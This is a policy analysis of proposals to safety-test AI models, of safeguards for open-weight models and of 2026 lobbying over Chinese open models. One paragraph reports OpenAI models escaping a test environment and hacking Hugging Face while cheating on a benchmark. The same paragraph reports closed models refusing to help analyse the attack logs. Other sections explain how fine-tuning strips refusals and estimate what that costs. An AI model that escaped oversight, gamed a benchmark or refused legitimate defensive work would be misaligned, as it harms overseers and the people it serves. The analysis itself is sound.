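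The framework's thresholds, however, are generous to open developers. Anthropic suggested a revenue cutoff of about $100 million in 2025 and had raised it to $500 million by 2026. Kimi K2 would have fallen below the compute threshold, while Llama 3.1 would have brought Meta under the rules. Anthropic added that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei called for testing "all sufficiently capable models", which would cover efficient developers that the June framework left out.

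Hassabis was the only one of the three to address open models directly in the plan itself. He would exempt models from start-ups and universities if they were below the frontier. But he wanted the benchmarks to keep pace with AI's progress, so it is unclear whether an open model a few months behind the leaders would be tested. If the required scores rose with the frontier, such a model might never qualify for testing, even if it had all the abilities that had alarmed testers a year earlier. Hassabis told Axios that open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear abilities within 18 months, so he presumably wanted these models tested, but a rising threshold could exclude them.

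Two of his smaller requirements assume that the developer keeps control of the model after release. He wanted labs to fix critical vulnerabilities found after release, but the publisher of an open model can only post a corrected version and hope people switch to it. He also wanted AI-generated images to carry a digital watermark, which someone running an open model could turn off.

### One test, two models

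Suppose Northgate and Fieldstone, the invented seller and publisher, have trained models with the same dangerous ability. A tester gives each model 100 tasks that someone making a pathogen would need help with. A model passes if it gives useful help with at most five of them.

Without its refusal training, either model helps with 80 tasks. With the training in place, a skilled tester can still get either one to help with 20. Both companies add a filter, which blocks 16 of those 20 answers. Northgate also monitors its customers and suspends the tester's account before two of the remaining four tasks are finished, so its score is two. Fieldstone can't monitor its users, so its score is four. But anyone who downloads Fieldstone's model can delete the filter and fine-tune away the refusals, which brings the score back to 80.

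The result depends on what the rule tells the tester to measure.

| Rule | Northgate | Fieldstone |
|---|---|---|
| Test the bare model, without safeguards | 80: fails | 80: fails |
| Test the system exactly as supplied | 2: passes | 4: passes |
| Test the system after any changes users can make | 2: passes | 80: fails |
| Allow staged release, counting outside defences | 2: passes at once | 2 through its own API, then 4 a year later: passes late |
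| Give credit for safeguards built into the weights | 2: passes | 5 after a limited attack: passes; 30 after a stronger one: fails |

Testing each model without its safeguards treats the two companies identically, but it would keep Northgate's product off the market even though its safeguards work. If each system is tested exactly as supplied, both pass, but the public learns almost nothing about Fieldstone's model, since criminals would remove the filter first. The third rule follows OpenAI's 2024 advice to NTIA to test what a malicious user could do to an open model after release. It tests both products most realistically, and only the closed one passes.

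Under staged release, Fieldstone first offers its model through an API, with the same monitoring as Northgate. Meanwhile, the companies that make DNA to order improve their screening. A year later, the tester finds that 76 of the 80 tasks no longer get anyone closer to a pathogen, because nobody will supply the materials. Fieldstone's score falls to four, so it can publish the model. By then Northgate may be selling a better one. If the rule ignored outside defences, Fieldstone's score would still be 80.

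For the last rule, Fieldstone trains a new version that never learns the relevant virology. It helps with three tasks at first, five after the tester spends a modest budget trying to teach it the missing knowledge, and 30 after the tester spends a much larger one. The official who sets the budget therefore also decides whether Fieldstone passes. The new version also can't help an honest vaccine researcher, whereas Northgate can verify that researcher's identity and switch the help on.

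Northgate's score of two assumes that nobody steals its weights. A thief could strip the safeguards just as Fieldstone's users can. If the tester averaged the scores with and without a theft, weighted by their probability, a 4% chance of theft would raise Northgate's score to 5.1 and it would fail. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, summarises a similar point from the industry letter defending open weights, that closed models can be breached or misused and so are not inherently safe. A thief would probably keep the weights private, though, while anyone could download Fieldstone's.

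OpenAI and Anthropic would give Northgate credit for its safeguards. OpenAI wanted CAISI to assess the safeguards and the risk of "the deployed system". Anthropic's test is whether models "as deployed" are too dangerous "even taking active safeguards into account". Neither company explained what "deployed" means for a file that people download, so a regulator could apply the second rule in the table or the third. Hassabis did not say whether safeguards would count.

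The same wording could help open models in government offices. OpenAI wanted evaluations of systems for federal use to cover both the model and the safeguards around it. An agency that ran Fieldstone's model on its own servers could add filters and monitor its staff, and the resulting system might score as well as Northgate's.

### Safeguards that survive a download

An open developer's best chance of passing the stricter tests is to make the model itself less dangerous. Researchers have tried two main ways of doing this.

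One safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning such models to restore the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, and did better than the alternatives against all but one of the attacks. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it weakened two other kinds of safeguard. An attack on the models' internal signals worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions.

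Although those 300 million tokens are a lot of text, fine-tuning on them takes little computing. For a model with 70 billion weights, it takes about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, that is about 88 chip-hours, or $175. A determined attacker could afford to train on much more text than the researchers did. Finding enough useful text might be harder, but scientists publish a lot of virology research.

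The other way is to put the dangerous knowledge where the developer can remove it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to a model for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text always adjusted the virology module but adjusted the rest of the model only some of the time, so much of what the model learned about virology ended up in the module. A developer could delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the full version for vetted researchers.

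Roland and colleagues tried this on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and it held up much better against fine-tuning than a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the removal was more effective in larger models.

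The method also worked better than filtering when data was badly labelled, which matters because nobody can perfectly sort the text used to train a large model. When only half the text was labelled, the model without its modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Models trained on filtered text did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. These percentages don't measure how much dangerous knowledge remained, because a model can predict much of a virology paper just by knowing English.

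None of this yet shows that a frontier open model could pass. Roland and colleagues attacked their models with only about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth as many as the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used, and they expect a stronger attacker to recover some of the lost ability. They measured how well the models predicted text, which is only indirect evidence of how much the models would help someone make a weapon. They also don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. Their largest model was tiny by 2026 standards. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights (2.8 trillion, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*).

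The subject of the test also matters. A company can remove much of a model's knowledge of virology without making it worse at writing contracts or software. Hacking ability is harder to remove without such losses, because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean removal may be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. On this evidence, Fieldstone could plausibly pass a biology test if it planned for one before training and the tester's attack was modest. It would find a cybersecurity test much harder to pass unless it was willing to publish a model that was worse at programming.

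### A ban by another route?

Critics see the testing proposals as a way to remove open competitors without saying so. In August 2026, David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks expected AI models to face long queues like those at the DMV, the American driver-licensing office. Axios thought the requirements would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers to meet than for labs that already employ the necessary lawyers and security teams. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called Anthropic's position defensible in principle but pointed out that it came from a well-funded lab.

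The critics' best argument is that the leading labs would help write the tests. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop some of its methods with frontier developers, and Hassabis wanted the first tests written in consultation with the leading labs. Khan warned that a neutral law is in effect an industry regime if the industry writes the benchmarks it relies on. In the example, the outcome for Fieldstone depended on the size of the tester's fine-tuning budget and on whether DNA screening counted. A lab could influence details like these in a technical meeting that few outsiders would notice. Hassabis proposed giving open-source developers some protection through seats on the board, and he wanted the body to write its own tests eventually.

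Defenders can answer that the unequal result is accurate, because criminals could get help with 80 tasks from Fieldstone's model and with two from Northgate's. To make the results equal, the tester would have to either credit Fieldstone with safeguards that anyone can delete or ignore Northgate's working safeguards. Just Security published an argument for making access to the American market depend on safety tests for every model, rather than banning Chinese open-weight ones. In a post that Kahn quotes, Amodei said in his defence that Anthropic tries to write rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

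The exemptions protect small developers as long as they stay behind the frontier. Khan compared OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it catches up with the leaders. OpenAI gave no threshold, so nobody can tell when the requirements would start to apply. Khan also found that OpenAI's proposed duty to report serious incidents has a gap that favours open models. A company that has published its weights can't see most incidents, so in practice the duty would fall mainly on closed labs, which suggests that OpenAI didn't design it to burden open competitors.

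Defenders have a weaker answer on marginal risk, which NTIA made central to its 2024 report. None of the three proposals requires the tester to check whether people can already download an equally dangerous model. The omission would hurt American publishers most. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why foreign companies would submit to American approval at all. The United States could stop American cloud companies from hosting an untested Chinese model, but it could not stop people from downloading the file from a server abroad. Amodei conceded in July that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons.

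The charge of a disguised ban therefore does not fit OpenAI's blueprint, which would let Fieldstone publish even after a terrible result. It could fit Anthropic's and Hassabis's plans if the tester counted everything users can do to a model and gave publishers no realistic way to pass, but neither plan requires that. In his July post, Amodei wrote that testing should establish whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, and he mentioned the research on removable modules as a promising method. Anthropic had supplied computing power for that research. This is some evidence that Anthropic wants open developers to be able to pass, though a closed lab could also use the method to serve different customers from one model. A clause in Anthropic's framework giving credit for safeguards built into the weights would be better evidence, and Anthropic could add one with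 very little downside.

Microsoft and OpenAI also supported both testing and open release that month. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly praised Hassabis's plan, according to Axios. Ten days after the plan appeared, Microsoft organised the letter defending open weights, which OpenAI later signed. The two positions are compatible only if open models can pass the tests or mostly fall below the threshold. Neither company had to say which it expected, because the government had not made any test compulsory. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported shortly afterwards that the Trump administration was close to issuing a voluntary review process for advanced models.

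## Private lobbying on open models reported in Washington in July 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis published their testing plans, so anyone can check what they asked for. In July 2026 reporters began to describe what OpenAI and Anthropic were telling officials in private. These reports are the most direct evidence that closed labs have tried to get open competitors restricted. But the reporters relied almost entirely on unnamed sources and seldom explained what a "ban" or a "restriction" would have meant in practice.

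### Kimi K3 and the plans already on file

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and within days officials were again discussing action against Chinese open models. Some had wanted it since 2025, when the administration considered four measures, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published on 20 July. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The White House considered an executive order allowing companies to host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Commerce also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.

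The hosting order would have come close to a ban. Cloud companies can't prove that a model with a trillion weights contains no hidden flaw, so few would have accepted the liability. The hypothetical firm that ranks job applicants would have struggled to rent a machine for its Chinese model.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four plans. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and officials more worried about national security had gained influence. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing.

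This history makes it hard to measure the labs' influence. Parts of the government wanted to act against Chinese developers anyway, so a ban in July would not have proved that OpenAI or Anthropic had caused it.

According to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026), Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business on 21 July that the United States could sanction foreign developers for stealing from American companies, by which he meant distillation. He also wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, though Axios pointed out that the government had no detailed safety standards for American models either.

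### Repeated proposals for a ban

The most serious claim about the labs comes from a single source close to the administration, who told Axios that leading AI labs "or their allies" had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea to ban open-source models. If the approaches began when President Trump took office in January 2025, there would have been about four to six by July 2026.

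Axios did not name the labs. The allies could be a trade association, an investor or a think tank, and such a group might propose a ban without any lab asking it to, much as the Center for AI Policy asked NTIA for restrictions in 2024. It is also unclear whether the proposals covered all open models or only Chinese ones. A general ban would have outlawed OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, so if either company was involved, it more likely had Chinese models in mind. The same reasoning does not apply to Anthropic, which had no open-weight model.

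The source was not neutral, having also told Axios that the measures under discussion would have a chilling effect on American companies that rely on Chinese models. That worry is reasonable, but someone who holds it might describe a lab's vague warning as a proposal for a ban. However, four to six approaches would have had several witnesses, so other officials should be able to confirm or deny the account.

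On 19 July, David Sacks made a similar charge under his own name, writing on X that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He described them as a duopoly by revenue and urged the rest of Silicon Valley to state its position. As an outside adviser to the White House, Sacks may have known about private approaches, but he mentions no meeting or document in the posts that Axios quotes. He had long warned about regulatory capture, so his post adds little evidence for the anonymous account.

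### Government reviews for competitors

Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati of The Information described a more specific campaign, citing an unspecified number of unnamed sources. The administration was due to complete a framework for evaluating frontier models by 1 August, and OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly lobbying quietly for it to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The two labs had also discussed how government and industry could develop a test to decide which models needed an extended review, based on abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking.

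Some of the competitors objected. They wanted the government to focus on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because these were the most capable and so potentially the most dangerous.

The labs were asking for a duty that would apply to them as well as their competitors. More than most of what they put in writing, this request fits the accusation that they want to slow those competitors. Their earlier proposals usually set high thresholds that spared companies behind the frontier, but this time they wanted the government to review the models of companies that The Information called "lagging".

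It would also make sense for a lab that was tired of being the only one delayed. The government had already held up models from OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. An executive order of 2 June let companies submit models before release for a cybersecurity evaluation of up to 30 days, according to *Sam Altman*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government. Suppose Northgate, the invented seller of access, is three months ahead of Fieldstone, the invented publisher of weights. Northgate would lose a third of its lead if it alone waited 30 days for a review, but none of it if both companies waited. It would therefore want Fieldstone reviewed even if it had no objection to open weights.

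The report's naming of Meta and SpaceX supports this explanation. The request concerned them because they were close competitors, and a review based on hacking ability would apply to them whether or not they published their weights.

Palazzolo and Efrati also reported that the two labs were raising alarms about Chinese open-source models. That part of the claim is harder to classify, because warning officials is different from asking them for a particular policy. An official might respond with a ban, a chip rule, more money for American open models or nothing at all. Axios also reported that week that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and described this as a shared position rather than a secret one.

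### The New York Times report

The New York Times later published the best-sourced account, which The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises. The newspaper spoke to more than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry. They described weeks of debate among Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and commerce secretary Howard Lutnick about whether the government should intervene much more aggressively.

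Five of these people said the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. The Decoder does not say how many sources supported that claim.

The word "restrictions" is ambiguous here. Anthropic had publicly requested tighter limits on chip sales to China since early 2025, and an official could accurately describe that as pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. The word could equally refer to the cloud ban, which would have removed Kimi K3 from most American businesses. The summary describes lobbying against Chinese competitors and does not mention any request to limit open-weight models from American companies such as Meta.

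The three reports agree on the fairly modest claim that OpenAI and Anthropic urged officials to take Chinese open models more seriously as a threat. Two outlets reported this from their own sources, and Axios reported the public version. Only Axios' single source mentioned a proposal to ban open models. Some of the same people may have spoken to more than one outlet, which would make the agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

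The labs' opponents also lobbied privately. According to the Times, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two labs would convince the White House and lock in their market position. They worked out a joint response through private messages, phone calls and video conferences. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the newspaper that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

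OpenAI's replies, as quoted by The Decoder and Axios, did not directly deny the claim. A spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open-weight models showed that the United States needed a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, and was not an argument against openness. OpenAI has not explained how open models would fit into that framework. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times, but Amodei had already published an answer.

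### The letter defending open weights

The public response began on Friday 24 July with Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies were among the first to sign. The three leading closed labs did not sign at first, and their absence quickly became the focus of attention, Masnick (2026) recalls in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, a post on the technology site Techdirt. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. A later version lists about 270 names, including Amazon, IBM, Mozilla, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz, but not Anthropic.

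The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued against a ban, saying that companies defending themselves against hackers need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked it to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

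The letter never mentions China, which made it easier for companies with different views to sign. OpenAI could agree with the whole letter and still ask for action against Moonshot, because a measure against one Chinese company for theft need not be a premature restriction on open models. OpenAI's signature is therefore good evidence that it didn't want to be seen opposing open weights, but we can infer little from it about what OpenAI requested privately. The same is true of Google's signature, though The Information and The Decoder do not describe Google as lobbying against Chinese models.

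Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that a company's source of revenue often predicted its position: sellers of chips and cloud computing gain from every additional model, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public with businesses built on closed models.

Nvidia followed the letter by launching the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, a group that promotes open models as tools for defence against hackers. Its first members were SpaceX's AI division, the start-up Thinking Machines and more than 25 others. It had more than 230 members when the Times report appeared.

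An incident that month gave the alliance a good example. OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused for security reasons, so the company ran open models on its own machines. The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model nobody else can switch off or limit, but not that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Closed labs could also reduce the problem by refusing fewer requests from verified security teams.

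### Amodei's denial and his three requests

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his answer the same day Nvidia announced the alliance. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called them "a public good" as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. He named two dangers that concerned him more than open release. One was an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than the United States and using it for military superiority or repression. The other was people misusing powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

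He argued that a ban on business use would not deter criminals or affect the Chinese military. The military could train its most dangerous model in secret and never publish it, and American rules on open weights would not prevent that.

Instead, Amodei wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He also wanted policies to deter industrial-scale distillation, and he wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

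Amodei agreed with much of Nvidia's letter, including its claims that open weights expand access and give customers more control. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence could take years to prepare even with an effort like the American COVID-19 vaccine programme.

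His objection is reasonable, but he overstated what he was objecting to. The signatories wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety" and never used the word "necessarily". A more practical disagreement is over when the government should act. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted tests to find the danger before anyone published the model. The two sides could still agree if a failed test counted as a demonstration, but if "harms" is read literally, the government would have to wait for an attack.

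Critics were not satisfied. In the second half of his headline, Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He dismissed the claim that distillation is theft because Anthropic had itself trained on other people's work, including pirated books, and had to pay the authors a large settlement. He also doubted that Moonshot could have built K3 from Fable 5, which had been on sale only briefly and was offline for part of that time.

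Masnick's headline fairly describes what two of the three requests would do to Chinese models, at least those whose developers depend on American chips and Claude's answers. It's much less fair for American open models. Reflection AI, an American start-up that publishes its weights, could still buy as many chips as it could afford, and Amodei welcomed proposals that exempt less capable models from testing. Anthropic's requests would let American companies keep publishing open models and leave the best existing Chinese ones available, but they would make the next Chinese model worse. That distinction may matter little to customers who rely on Kimi because it is cheap.

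### Can the denial and the reports both be true?

Amodei denied asking for a ban, while the sources described bans, restrictions and warnings. Whether his denial contradicts their accounts depends on what Anthropic requested in private. The table compares several possibilities.

| What Anthropic might have requested | Could an official call it a ban on open models? | Would it contradict Amodei's denial? |
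|---|---|---|
| Forbid American companies to use open-weight models from any country | Yes | Yes |
| Forbid them to use Chinese open-weight models | Yes | Yes; he specifically rejects this |
| Impose Treasury sanctions on Moonshot for distillation | Yes, if Americans could no longer deal with Moonshot | Probably not; he asks for measures to deter distillation |
| Put Moonshot on the Entity List | Loosely | Probably not |
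| Stop chip sales to China | No, though it would restrict Chinese rivals | No; he requests it openly |
| Test every highly capable model before release | Only if open models had no realistic way to pass | No; he requests it openly |

The sanctions are the difficult case because severe ones can forbid Americans to do any business with a company, which would make most firms drop its models even if they could still download the files. Amodei wrote that a "blanket ban" was not the right remedy for distillation, and summed up his position as opposing a ban on open-weight models "as a category". Neither phrase rules out a measure that removes one company's models from the American market. He may have chosen them only to be precise, but saying outright that Anthropic had not asked for sanctions on Moonshot would have answered more of the accusation.

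The Entity List causes a similar confusion. Axios wrote that listing the Chinese labs would effectively cut off American access without a licence, but the list mainly restricts exports. A lab that suggested the listing may therefore have been thinking of chip exports, while an official who opposed it was thinking of American downloads of the models.

Axios' source could also be right even if Anthropic never requested such a ban. Another lab could have proposed it, or an ally could have done so on its own initiative. Amodei spoke only for himself and his company.

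Taken literally, the denial conflicts only with the strongest reading of one anonymous remark. It is compatible with The Information's report and probably with the Times'. Everyone was likely telling something close to the truth, in that the labs warned officials about Chinese models and asked for measures that would hurt the companies behind them, and their opponents took this as a campaign against open source. The denial would deserve less trust if a second official or a document described Anthropic proposing a ban.

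A private request by OpenAI for restrictions on Chinese rivals would be consistent with its public position. In March 2025, the company suggested that data centres in favoured countries might have to exclude some Chinese models.

### What the lobbying reports add

The labs' quarterly lobbying reports leave out what they requested, but they show that both companies expanded their lobbying quickly.

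| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| April–June 2025 | $910,000 | $620,000 |
| July–September 2025 | about $1 million | $920,000 |
| October–December 2025 | about $800,000 | $890,000 |
| January–March 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |

The figures for early 2025 come from Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025), which also records $150,000 spent by OpenAI's non-profit arm in the second quarter. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), except Anthropic's fourth-quarter figure, which is the company's $3.1 million total for 2025, as given by Axios, minus its spending in the first three quarters. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed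 with Trump administration* gives higher figures for Anthropic's third and fourth quarters, $1.18 million and $1.1 million. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* gives the exact amount for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026.

Google and Microsoft still spent more in the same quarter. Axios reported $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft, while Issue One counted $5.3 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

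*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for April to June, but the companies' own figures for those months total only $4.4 million. POGO evidently counts something more, perhaps fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, so its total isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

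Anthropic had other urgent reasons to spend more on lobbying, so the increase does not necessarily mean it lobbied more on open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February after a dispute over using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its models. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) listed military purchasing and acceptable use, the subjects of the Pentagon dispute, among the topics of its first-quarter lobbying.

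Anthropic's reports are unusually detailed. For the first quarter, Anthropic (2026) listed "Export Controls and Distillation" and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which it connected with both subjects. For the second, its *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists more than a dozen bills, including the MATCH Act (under export controls), the Chip Security Act, and bills on children's safety, jobs and military AI. Distillation appears both on its own line and on one shared with export controls. No entry in either report mentions open-source or open-weight models, though "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" is broad enough to cover almost any AI topic, including those models. The reports closely match Amodei's public requests on chips and distillation.

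One bill listed in both reports, the annual defence authorisation bill for 2027, did come to affect open models. Zhou describes section 1651 of the Senate's version, which would bar the Defense Department from buying or using models from a list of Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The ban would also cover "derivative models" that others make from them by fine-tuning or distillation. Anthropic reported lobbying on the bill's provisions about AI, national security and export controls, which could include this section. But Anthropic also had its own dispute with the Pentagon to settle, and the report does not show that it asked for a ban on purchases.

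The second-quarter report adds the Commerce and Treasury departments to the agencies Anthropic's lobbyists contacted. The Treasury's addition is of interest because the department administers sanctions and Bessent made his threat three weeks after the quarter ended. The report does not prove that the contacts concerned sanctions, since Anthropic listed the same agencies for many subjects and needed the government's help to get its own models back on sale.

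OpenAI's forms are far less useful. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 names no bill, and Axios found only general topics in the company's reports for the first half of 2026.

### What the government did by December

The administration backed away from a ban within weeks. The Times reported that the administration had changed course after the outcry from Silicon Valley and was focusing on making American models more competitive. The letter and the private campaign behind it probably contributed to the change. But the administration had already shelved the blacklist in June for diplomatic reasons, and industry officials expected no harsh measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. It may have had little intention of confronting China that summer, regardless of what the companies told it.

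The framework due on 1 August was never likely to give OpenAI and Anthropic the full equality they reportedly wanted, because the order behind it, which OpenAI had supported and helped to prepare, made the evaluations voluntary. Officials could invite Meta to submit a model but couldn't force it to, and they had even less influence over a company in Beijing. They had more influence over developers that feared the consequences of refusing, which after the events of June was truer of OpenAI and Anthropic than of their competitors.

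Congress took up narrower measures in the autumn. On 1 October, a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced the China FIREWALL Act. According to Zhou, it would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The hypothetical hiring firm could still sell its product built on a Chinese model to private employers, but would lose every federal customer. Neither this bill nor the defence provision had become law by mid-October.

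Sacks suggested that the labs' defences against distillation could make government action on open models less necessary. Anthropic reported that measures it introduced in October had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. If that figure is accurate, the company has weakened its own best argument for punishing Chinese developers, which would be surprising if its complaint about distillation had mainly been a pretext. But it also had a business reason to stop the copying.

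The administration's most important later step concerned chips. In November it issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Without such rules, Chinese developers who can't buy the chips can rent them over the internet from data centres abroad. The rules come close to what Amodei had asked for in his post, where he urged the government to close off workarounds as well as smuggling. They restrict access to computing power, so a Chinese developer can't avoid them by keeping its weights private.

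By October, the labs' lobbying had moved on to competition law, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Meta was again the biggest spender among the large technology companies, at $5.9 million for the quarter. AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow down AI development together. Officials called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The effect on open-weight developers would depend on who had to slow down. If only the closed labs did, Moonshot and Reflection would have more time to catch up. If the labs persuaded the government to hold everyone to the same pace, an open developer a few months behind might have to stay that far behind.
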